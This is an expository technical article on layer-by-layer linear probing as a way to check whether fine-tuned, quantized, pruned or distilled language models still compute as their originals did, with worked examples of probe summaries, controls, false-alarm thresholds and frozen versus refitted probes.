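# Layer-by-layer probing as a test of whether a modified model still computes the same way

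## What it means for a modified model to compute the same way

Developers usually modify a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, after its first round of training. They train it further on new material, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or try to remove dangerous knowledge. Layer-by-layer probing measures how well a simple classifier can detect some fact about the input, such as whether a passage is in French, from the network's internal numbers at each layer, or stage of processing. Researchers who probe a model before and after a modification get two curves of the classifier's performance across layers, and they often take a difference between the curves as a sign that the model now computes its answers differently.

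If a compressed model gets the same benchmark score as its original, that does not establish that the two give the same answers, let alone that they reach them in the same way. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each pairing a compressed model with its original on the same test questions. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different questions right. Across the 145, the median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model on a 198-question test, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh warns that equal counts arise easily on so short a test, and that the case belongs to an older, noisier batch of compressed models. The case shows how changes can cancel, but it is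 weak evidence of their usual size.

### Layers, activations and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads them, computes an update, and adds the update to what it read:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

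Here $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ stands for the layer's own computation, which consists of an attention step (it fetches information from other tokens) and a small feed-forward network (it transforms the vector at each position). After $L$ layers the state is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The residual stream is a running sum that each layer adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. What an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer affects only the layers after it, so if an engineer alters only layer 20's weights, every earlier layer processes a given text exactly as before.

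An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations of a single layer. A researcher runs labelled text through the model, records each activation $h$, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one class and low for the other. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), for example, used 2,000 French and 2,000 non-French passages for one of its probes. Fitting the probe does not change the model.

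A common measure of a probe's performance is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example (a French passage) above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A layer profile plots the AUC at every layer against depth.

The modifications differ in how they change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, so that a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA of rank 4 trains 32,768 numbers and leaves about 16.8 million frozen. Unlearning is usually further training meant to remove one body of knowledge and keep the rest.

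Quantization rounds weights, and sometimes activations, so that they can be stored in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero and tends to do more damage. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found much larger losses in pruned models than in quantized ones, especially under a scheme that zeroes two weights in every group of four. Distillation trains a new and usually smaller network, the student, to imitate a teacher. A quantized or fine-tuned model keeps the layers of its reference model (the model before modification), so layer 12 has an obvious counterpart, but it may not have one in a student.

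### Three grades of sameness

"Computes the same way" can mean at least three things:

1. Same outputs: on the inputs that someone has tested, the modified model answers as the reference model does.
2. Same readable information: the same properties of the input are readable at the same layers, so the layer profiles coincide.
3. Same mechanism: the same internal steps cause the answer, so that interfering with a step has the same effect in both models.

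Ordinary testing addresses the "same outputs" grade, which is harder to establish than it looks. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found the changes that Singh later counted, which they named "flips", in compressed models whose accuracy had barely moved. Whether a model passes can also depend on the scoring rule. *ACE-Compression* reports a quantized 7-billion-parameter model that kept a score of 0.72 on school mathematics problems under a lenient reading of its answers, while its score under a strict reading fell from 0.34 to 0.17.

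Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference comes from the final classification layer. However, networks with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar activations.

Two programs can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. For example, two programs might both add whole numbers below 100. One adds column by column. To compute 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, stores a carry of 1, and then adds 4, 3 and the carry to get 85. The other starts at 47 and counts up 38 times. They agree on all 10,000 possible pairs of inputs, so comparing their outputs in that range can't distinguish them. Changing an internal value can. If the stored carry is forced to zero, the column program returns 75, while the counting program has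 no carry to change. Inputs outside the range can also reveal the difference, since a program with only two columns fails on three-digit numbers and the counting program still works.

Real networks do this as well. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59, that is, to add and keep the remainder after division by 59. The networks learned to place the 59 numbers around circles, like hours on a dial, so that $a$ sits at angle $wa$ for some fixed step $w$. From there some of them ran what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles, an operation that requires multiplying the inputs:

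$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle and checks which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the slice gives the answer. Unlike the Clock, this method has trouble with two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint's distance from the centre is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so their midpoint lands close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. A network can compensate by using several circles with different steps at once.

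Zhong and colleagues then cut one network of each kind down to its three main circles. The Clock network still scored 100%, and the Pizza network dropped to 91.4%. Both networks start from the same kind of circle but use it differently in later steps, so a probe on the starting vectors would have revealed little of the difference between them.

Researchers disagree about how different two ways of computing a result must be to count as different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a Clock and a Pizza network and found that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of identifying a number from partial information about its remainders. At that level of abstraction, the two networks use the same mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*,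 Sun and Toneva (2026) define interpretations relative to a chosen level of abstraction and call two interpretations equivalent when every model that implements one also implements the other.

Sun and Toneva tested the idea on 600 small transformers, all more than 96% accurate at telling whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Between them, the models used six hand-written procedures, four that sort the list and two that count. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures. So, at least on this measure, how far two models share a mechanism seems to be a matter of degree.

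A difference in wiring is even weaker evidence that two models compute differently. Researchers call the subset of components that produces a behaviour a circuit. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) measured circuits in 30 separately trained networks with perfect accuracy and found that ten needed two components, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. These differences don't establish that the networks use different methods, because circuits with different connections can do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou and Niu, 2026) found this in 75 circuits for copying a sequence, extracted from five language models using words of different frequency. The circuits' internal states were interchangeable between frequency bands. A test of whether a modified model has kept its mechanism therefore has to fix a level of description beforehand, because the answer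 can depend on that level.

### Where layer profiles come from

Linguists and machine-learning researchers were fitting classifiers to network activations by about 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put a linear classifier, or probe, at every layer of an image classifier and compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output, hardly ever rising from one layer to the next.

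A linear probe's accuracy can rise with depth even though each layer can only preserve or lose information about the photograph. This happens because the layers rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it. A layer profile therefore tracks how accessible a property is, and a low score at an early layer does not mean that the property is missing there.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault that the training results didn't reveal. They built a 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, so half the network was contributing nothing.

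The best-known profile of a language model came three years later, in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied BERT, a text-reading transformer from Google, using eight linguistic labelling tasks. For each task they trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by those gains, to find the depth at which BERT typically resolves the task. The tasks followed the textbook order: parts of speech early, then phrase structure and grammatical dependencies, then who did what to whom, and last which expressions refer to the same thing.

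The model did not always follow that order on individual sentences. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto a city, and changed the label to a sports team only after they had identified it as the thing being smoked. The paper also notes that a probe may miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reported that models of BERT's type need little word-order information to score well on both probes and ordinary tasks. Since most of English grammar depends on word order, this result casts doubt on the idea that such models follow the steps of a traditional grammatical analysis at all.

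### The inference, in both directions

These studies described one network at a time. Comparing a modified model's layer-by-layer profile with that of its reference model tests whether the two compute the same way, and this test involves two separate inferences.

A shift in the probing profile shows that the processing changed only if nothing else could have caused the shift. Chance in fitting the probe, the choice of test sentences, and a harmless rearrangement of the same information must all be ruled out, so that $P(\text{shift} \mid \text{same processing})$ is close to zero. Otherwise, the test can give a false positive.

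The inference *the profile held, therefore the processing did not change* assumes that any change in processing worth knowing about would alter how readable this particular property is to this kind of probe at these layers. $P(\text{hold} \mid \text{changed processing})$ must be close to zero, and where it is not, the diagnostic will miss some changes. Inferring changed processing from a changed profile requires a different assumption. Neither assumption implies the other, just as a smoke detector that goes off at burnt toast can still fail to go off in a real fire.

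Both inferences are in current use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models of brain-wave recordings before and after fine-tuning. The profiles were similar in the early layers and tended to separate from the middle onwards, which the paper takes to mean that the later layers had gained task-specific structure. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on top of a quantized model. There, the profiles differed mainly in how strongly the layers supported the prediction and hardly at all in where the information appeared. Whether that counts as a shift depends on which statistic of the curve one compares.

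*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a language model through 13 checkpoints of training that rewards answers a program can verify. The share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 0.580 to 0.613, but a probe for information about errors gave nearly the same layer-by-layer profile at every checkpoint, with an AUC that started at 0.498 at the bottom and peaked at 0.833 in the middle layers. The paper concludes that the model's internal representation of errors had not changed. It defends the assumption that a stable profile means a stable representation by arguing that the same method does detect change when change is present.

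*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports the same pattern but interprets it more tentatively. A rank-4 LoRA improved a vision-language model's answers to questions about diagrams, while linear probes could read the diagrams' content at each layer about as well as before. The fine-tuning may have taught the model to use signals it already had. The paper allows that training may instead have changed nonlinear steps or late decoding stages that a linear probe cannot detect, in which case the representations changed but the probe results did not show it.

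## How a layer profile is measured and compared

To judge whether a profile has shifted, a researcher needs two curves measured in the same way and an estimate of how much such curves differ when nothing of interest has changed. Drawing the curves is fairly simple, but estimating that variation takes more work. Without the estimate, a researcher could mistake almost any difference for a finding.

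### From a set of texts to a curve

The researcher picks a concept and collects texts that have it and texts that don't. The two groups should use mostly the same words. If every harmful request in the set mentions bombs or poison, a probe can reach a high score by detecting those words, and it will still do so after almost any modification of the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probed four models for harmful requests with XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts in which both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" counts as safe and "How can I kill a person?" as unsafe.

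Minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only a word or two, are another common choice, but the differing word can still give the label away. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier based only on which words occurred distinguished the morally loaded sentences from the neutral ones with 86% accuracy. A harder set contrasted milder words whose moral weight depends on the rest of the sentence, as when someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The word-based classifier's accuracy on that set was 63%.

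A profile is specific to one model and one concept, so a profile measured for one concept can't be assumed to hold for others. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small transformers and Mamba models (a recurrent alternative to the transformer) on several tasks. When the task was to track whether a string had contained an odd or even number of ones, the answer became gradually easier to read across the transformer's layers but stayed hard to read in Mamba until the last layer. When the task was to track how deeply brackets were nested, a probe scored perfectly from the transformer's lowest layer, while in Mamba its score improved layer by layer.

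Next the researcher runs the texts through both models and records the activations. The tokens must be identical, which is why Tsatsos used raw text without the formatting that chat models normally get. The activations should come from a fixed position, such as the last token or, in Tsatsos's case, the average of the last eight. Averaging over a whole text lets its length affect the result. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, studied programs whose average length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. In one model, the similarity between a programming language's averaged activations and those of English problem descriptions had a rank correlation with program length as high as 0.96. They measured similarity, not probe scores, but a probe could also use length to distinguish the classes if one class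 had longer texts.

The profile also depends on where in each layer the state is read. Jiang warns that for some models, the standard software option for saving every layer's state returns the last layer's state after a final rescaling step, so the last point on the curve measures something different from the rest.

At each layer the researcher then fits a probe. With activations $x_i$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, regularised logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

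$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)$$

The sum grows when the classifier's answers are wrong or uncertain, and the term before it grows with large weights. A smaller $C$ shrinks the weights more. This is needed because a linear classifier with more coordinates than prompts can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Tsatsos had 450 prompts and, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 4,096 coordinates per activation. Tsatsos also standardised each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the training prompts, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large.

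A perfect score on the training texts means so little that only the score on unseen texts counts, and those texts should not closely resemble the training texts. If one half of a minimal pair is in the training set and the other half is in the test set, the probe can rely on their shared wording. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterparts, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test set. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) probed for relations between words, such as synonymy, and allowed no word to appear in both training and test pairs. Reblitz-Richardson used a stricter test for the harder moral sentences, with a type of construction absent from training. The probe still scored 85%, while the word-based classifier fell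 to 60%.

The researcher repeats all this with other random splits to see how much the curve changes. For logistic regression, the random seed affects the result mainly through the split, because the minimisation has a single solution. The spread across folds tends to understate the uncertainty. Any two of Tsatsos's folds share six of their seven training groups, so their results are correlated. Tsatsos therefore calls the confidence intervals "nominal" and relies more on agreement between the four model families and on a separate set of prompts.

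Finally, the researcher repeats the procedure on the modified model with the same texts, token positions, splits and value of $C$. The comparisons below assume that probes are refitted on each model's own activations. A frozen probe, carried over unchanged from the reference model, measures something different.

### Summarising the curve

Four numbers commonly summarise a profile. Peak accuracy is the highest score at any layer, and the peak layer is where that score occurs. The onset layer is the first layer whose score passes a threshold fixed in advance. The centre of mass is the average layer index, with each layer $\ell$ weighted by its score $a_\ell$:

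$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

Suppose a model has five layers and a concept has two equally common classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The table compares the reference model with two modified versions. In the "delayed" model, the concept becomes readable one layer later. In the "weakened" model, the probe's advantage over guessing is half as large as in the reference model at every layer.

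| | Reference | Delayed | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at layers 0 to 4 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 |
| Peak accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Peak layer | 3 or 4 (tied) | 4 | 3 or 4 (tied) |
| Onset layer at threshold 0.75 | 2 | 3 | never reached |
| Centre of mass, raw | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.18 |
| Centre of mass, chance subtracted | 2.92 | 3.38 | 2.92 |

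The onset layer moves from layer 2 to layer 3, which matches the delay exactly. The raw centre of mass barely changes, from $8.50/3.70 = 2.30$ for the reference model to $7.70/3.30 = 2.33$ for the delayed one, because a guessing probe scores 0.50 at every layer and that constant weight pulls the average towards the middle of the network. Subtracting 0.50 from every score first gives $3.50/1.20 = 2.92$ and $2.70/0.80 = 3.38$. The shift is still less than a full layer because the network ends before the delayed curve's plateau is complete.

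These measures can mislead, as the weakened model shows. The concept has not moved to a later layer, yet the curve never reaches the onset threshold, and the raw centre of mass drops by 0.12, more than three times as far as it moved for the real delay. Only the chance-subtracted centre of mass is unchanged, but on its own it does not show that the probe has lost half its advantage, so it needs to be reported alongside peak accuracy.

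Subtracting chance makes the centre of mass unstable when the concept is barely readable. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 give a centre of mass of 3.0, but if the second score were 0.50, the denominator would be zero and the centre of mass would be undefined. Onset layers are similarly unstable near the threshold, where a fall from 0.76 to 0.74 at one layer can move the onset by a layer or more.

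Diera and Scherp found centres of mass near the middle of the network for all four word relations they studied, in three models of very different size. They calculated these from raw accuracies, and the peak accuracy was always less than 0.1 above the average over layers. The formula gives a centre of mass near the middle for any curve that flat, so the agreement between models is weak evidence about where the models process these relations.

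Some shifts are large enough that the choice of summary hardly matters. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) compared a speech model before and after fine-tuning on Garhwali, a language of northern India, using probes that transcribe speech from a single layer. Before fine-tuning, the best layer was layer 16, where the probe got 85.8% of words wrong. At layer 24, the top layer, it got 99.5% wrong. After fine-tuning, the top layer was the best, with 46.6% wrong. The error rate fell by only 9 percentage points at layer 4 but by 53 at layer 24, so fine-tuning had mostly changed what was readable in the upper layers.

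### Why the peak layer is unstable

In the worked example, two layers tie for the reference model's peak, and a change of 0.01 at either would break the tie. Where a curve is flat, the real differences between layers are smaller than the measurement error, so the error determines which layer scores highest.

Jiang found that on the bracket task, every architecture's probe scored exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, which makes the best layer "an argmax over ties". Among copies of one four-layer Mamba model trained from different seeds, the best layer varied between layers 2 and 3. Jiang therefore names the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum. In the table, this rule gives layer 3 for the reference model and layer 4 for the delayed one.

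The peak can vary by many layers even without exact ties. Tsatsos chose the best layer separately for each of the eight folds, using only that fold's training prompts. The choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from layer 27 to layer 45 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model was the same in every fold, so if fine-tuning appeared to move the peak by ten layers, a different selection of prompts could explain it.

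Closely related concepts can also peak at different layers in one model. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" They used a structural probe, which learns a distance between words that approximates the number of grammatical links separating them. They measured how much further apart "what" and "him" (or "he") were in the "expect" and "think" questions than in the "see" question. The "expect" and "think" effects peaked at different layers in all 13 models. These peaks are in effect size, not accuracy, but they have much the same implication for choosing a layer.

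Chen and Chin instead report the share of layers at which an effect appears in the predicted direction. For the "think" question, the median share was 94%. This measure does not depend on which layer ranks highest, but it cannot show where in the network a change occurred.

### What a probe can score without the concept

A high score can come from the probe's own capacity to learn, from the words of the input, or from the network's architecture, and each of these sources has its own control.

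One control is to shuffle the labels of the training texts and fit the probe again, which shows how high the procedure can score by luck, including by picking the best of many layers. This control is easy to pass. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe at layer 11 sorted texts into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, against 10.6% with shuffled labels and 10.0% for guessing. But a classifier using only the words reached 54.6%, and a probe on the token vectors that enter the first layer reached 54.5%. Most of the layer 11 probe's lead over guessing could therefore be obtained from the input to the first layer.

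Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter version of random labels. They gave each distinct word one random label, used everywhere the word occurs, so a probe can learn this control task only by memorising which word has which label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, because it was much better at memorising the random labels.

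Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Similarly, if fine-tuning made word identity easier to read at some layer, part-of-speech accuracy could rise there without any change in how the model represents grammar.

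Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticize selectivity because its control task gives each word a single label. They argue that this removes the ambiguity that makes the real task hard, since many English words can be either a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the control score also depends on the model and doesn't measure the probe alone. In a before-and-after comparison, it seems safer to plot the real and control scores as two separate curves than to report only their difference.

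A text-only classifier is the most useful control when a profile stays about the same after the model is modified. Its score is the same for both models because the texts are the same. If the probe does no better than this classifier, its profile may barely change even when the model changes greatly, because the probe can still use information about the words. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

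The margin between activation-based and text-only classifiers varies by concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an activation-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 for positive or negative sentiment, against 0.83 for a text-only one, which handles phrases like "not bad" poorly. For toxic language, the text-only AUC rose from 0.84 with 500 labelled examples to 0.90 with about 5,000, so a fair comparison gives both classifiers the same training set.

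Even an untrained network preserves a good deal of information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, and the probe did better than chance. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" if a probe can extract it, and "emergent" only if the probe also scores higher on the trained network than on an untrained one of the same design. If the untrained network scores 0.80 and the reference model scores 0.90, only the difference of 0.10 can be attributed to training.

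### Differences that accuracy misses

Accuracy measures how many activations fall on the right side of the probe's boundary, regardless of how far from it they lie. Once nearly all of them are on the right side, accuracy can barely increase. Reblitz-Richardson proposes also measuring each layer's fragility. The method adds random noise to the test activations at standard deviations $\sigma$ of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The layer's critical noise is the smallest $\sigma$ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. If accuracy never falls below 60%, the layer gets the maximum, 10.

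Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves an activation at distance $m$ from the boundary to the wrong side with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose all activations lie on the right side, at distance 0.5 in one model and 2 in a second. Without noise, both probes score 100%. At $\sigma = 3$, accuracy falls to about 57% in the first model and 75% in the second, so the critical noise is 3 in the first and 10 in the second.

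Reblitz-Richardson used LoRA to fine-tune an early version of OLMo-2, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, separately on three collections of text: fables and fairy tales, bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin as a neutral control. Peak probe accuracy was practically identical across the three models, at 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750, but average critical noise differed, at 7.38 for the fables, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for Darwin.

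The scale behind these averages is coarse, though. Critical noise dipped at 6 of the 16 layers after the fables, at 10 after the moral statements and at 7 after Darwin. The averages match a profile in which every dipping layer has a critical noise of 3 and every other layer has 10. For the fables, this gives $(6 \times 3 + 10 \times 10)/16 = 7.38$. So the fable and Darwin models differ by one step at one layer, and the moral-statement and Darwin models differ by one step at three layers.

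Critical noise also depends on the size of the activations. If fine-tuning doubled every activation, all the distances between them would double, and the layer would tolerate twice as much noise even though the classes overlapped just as much as before. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and suggests scaling the noise to the typical activation size at each layer, but did not run that check. The result is good evidence that the activations can change without accuracy showing it, but it is less certain that the information itself became less robust.

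### Setting an alarm threshold

An alarm threshold should reflect how much the chosen summary varies when nothing of interest has changed, and repeated fits can measure part of this variation. Suppose the AUC at some layer varies from split to split with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each model. If the errors are independent, the difference between the models has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.014$, so it will exceed 0.028 in either direction by chance about one time in twenty. Using the same splits for both models usually reduces this variation, because a hard test group lowers both scores. The researcher can then take the difference within each split and measure how much those differences vary.

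Measuring how much a profile moves under harmless training requires a set of models whose modifications are known to be harmless for the purpose at hand, such as copies of the reference model fine-tuned on neutral text with several random seeds. Refitting probes on the same two models cannot measure this. Reblitz-Richardson's Darwin model serves as this kind of control. Without it, a reader might attribute to the moral statements changes that any fine-tuning would have caused.

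Suppose harmless copies differ from the reference model by up to 0.06 AUC at the layer being compared. A suspect model that differs by 0.05 is well above the 0.028 expected from refitting but within the range that harmless training produces, so it should not raise an alarm.

The harmless models also give a false-alarm rate. The researcher computes the same summary for each of $n$ harmless models and raises an alarm only if the suspect model's shift is larger than all of theirs. If the suspect is harmless and its developers made it in a similar way, its shift is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ models, so the chance of a false alarm is $1/(n+1)$. That is 50% with one harmless model, 5% with 19, and 1% with 99.

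The same arithmetic limits tests based on shuffled labels. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probed a small language model at 32 points during its training, used 20 shuffles for each category of word. The smallest possible p-value was $1/21$, or about 0.048, so a result could pass the usual 5% level only by beating all 20 shuffles.

Testing every layer and every concept separately makes false alarms almost certain. An audit of 32 layers and 20 concepts involves 640 tests, so at a 5% level a harmless model will produce $640 \times 0.05 = 32$ false alarms on average. These will often occur in adjacent layers, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. Six adjacent layers over the threshold may therefore look like strong confirmation but come from a single chance result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration of this problem.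 Neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and, without correcting for the number of tests, found apparent brain responses.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 640 tests that gives a level of about 0.00008, which requires at least 12,799 shuffles per test to reach. Chen and Chin used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05k/640$, and passes every result up to that rank. If 100 tests pass, at most about five should be false alarms.

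An auditor who only needs a verdict on the whole model can avoid most of this by reducing each model to one number before testing. For example, the auditor can divide each of the 640 differences by its usual spread and keep the largest result. Comparing that number with the same number from 19 harmless models gives a false-alarm rate of 5% for the entire audit. This makes the test less sensitive, because a modest shift in one concept has to exceed the largest accidental shift among 640. The auditor can measure how small a change the test still catches by running it on models with deliberate changes of known size.

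## Telling information that moved from information that was lost

The profiles described so far come from refitted probes, which measure how well a linear classifier can detect the concept in the modified model, whatever direction it now lies along. A frozen probe measures whether the concept can still be detected along the direction learned on the reference model. If the frozen profile falls, the modification may have erased the information or only moved it, and comparing the frozen profile with the refitted one helps distinguish these cases.

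### Two profiles and four outcomes

At any layer, a researcher can compare both scores with the reference model's own. There are four main outcomes:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The concept is still readable along roughly the same direction |
| Falls | Holds | The information moved to another direction |
| Falls | Falls | The layer lost linearly readable information |
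| Holds | Rises | The old signal survives, and the classes are now easier to separate |

A refitted probe can score lower than the frozen one because it learns from limited data, even though refitting could in principle always arrive at the frozen probe's weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in the base version of Mistral-7B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, the frozen probe scored 95.8% and the probe refitted on the tuned model scored 95.9%. On statements about translations, the frozen probe scored 88.8% and the refitted one 84.1%. A refitted probe's score is therefore an estimate of what is readable, and a small drop in it may be noise.

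In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports a case in which both probes failed. Small language models were trained on synthetic stories, so the contents of each story were known exactly. One training objective pulled a model's activations towards reconstructions made from written descriptions of them. The model still predicted text as well as before, but even refitted probes lost accuracy on story details. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, but because the probes were linear, the result supports only the narrower claim that a linear classifier could no longer read it.

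A refitted probe often improves after ordinary post-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the tuned models' probes made 13% to 40% fewer errors than the base models' probes.

### What a rotation does to a frozen probe

A simple model shows how far a direction can turn before a frozen probe notices. Suppose the activations of each class form a round cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, centred on $\mu_0$ for one class and $\mu_1$ for the other. The class separation is the distance between the centres in units of the spread:

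$$d = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|}{\sigma}$$

The best linear probe for these clouds reads along the line joining the centres. Now take a frozen probe whose direction $w$, of length one, makes an angle $\theta$ with that line. The distance between the two classes' average scores is

$$w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \|\mu_1 - \mu_0\| \cos\theta$$

The scores still have standard deviation $\sigma$ because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The frozen probe therefore has a separation of $d\cos\theta$, which is a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the available separation.

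AUC follows from this. Subtract the score of a random negative example from that of a random positive one. The difference is normally distributed with mean $\sigma d\cos\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and AUC is the chance that it is above zero:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For a separation of 3, the formula gives these values:

| Rotation | Frozen probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC |
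|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 30° | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| 45° | 0.933 | 0.983 |
| 60° | 0.856 | 0.983 |
| 80° | 0.644 | 0.983 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.983 |

The frozen probe's AUC falls by only 0.016 over the first 30 degrees of rotation and by more than 0.3 between 45 and 90 degrees. A frozen probe can therefore have a good AUC despite considerable rotation.

A direction can rotate without lowering the frozen probe's AUC. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the original separation of 3 in place and adds a separation of 1.8 in a perpendicular direction. The line between the class centres turns by 31°, and the total separation grows to $\sqrt{3^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 3.5$. The frozen probe keeps its separation of 3 and AUC of 0.983, while a refitted probe reaches 0.993. The cosine rule still holds, because 3 is 86% of 3.5 and $\cos 31°$ is 0.86. However, the rule gives the frozen probe's separation as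 a share of the modified model's total separation, which may be larger than the reference model's.

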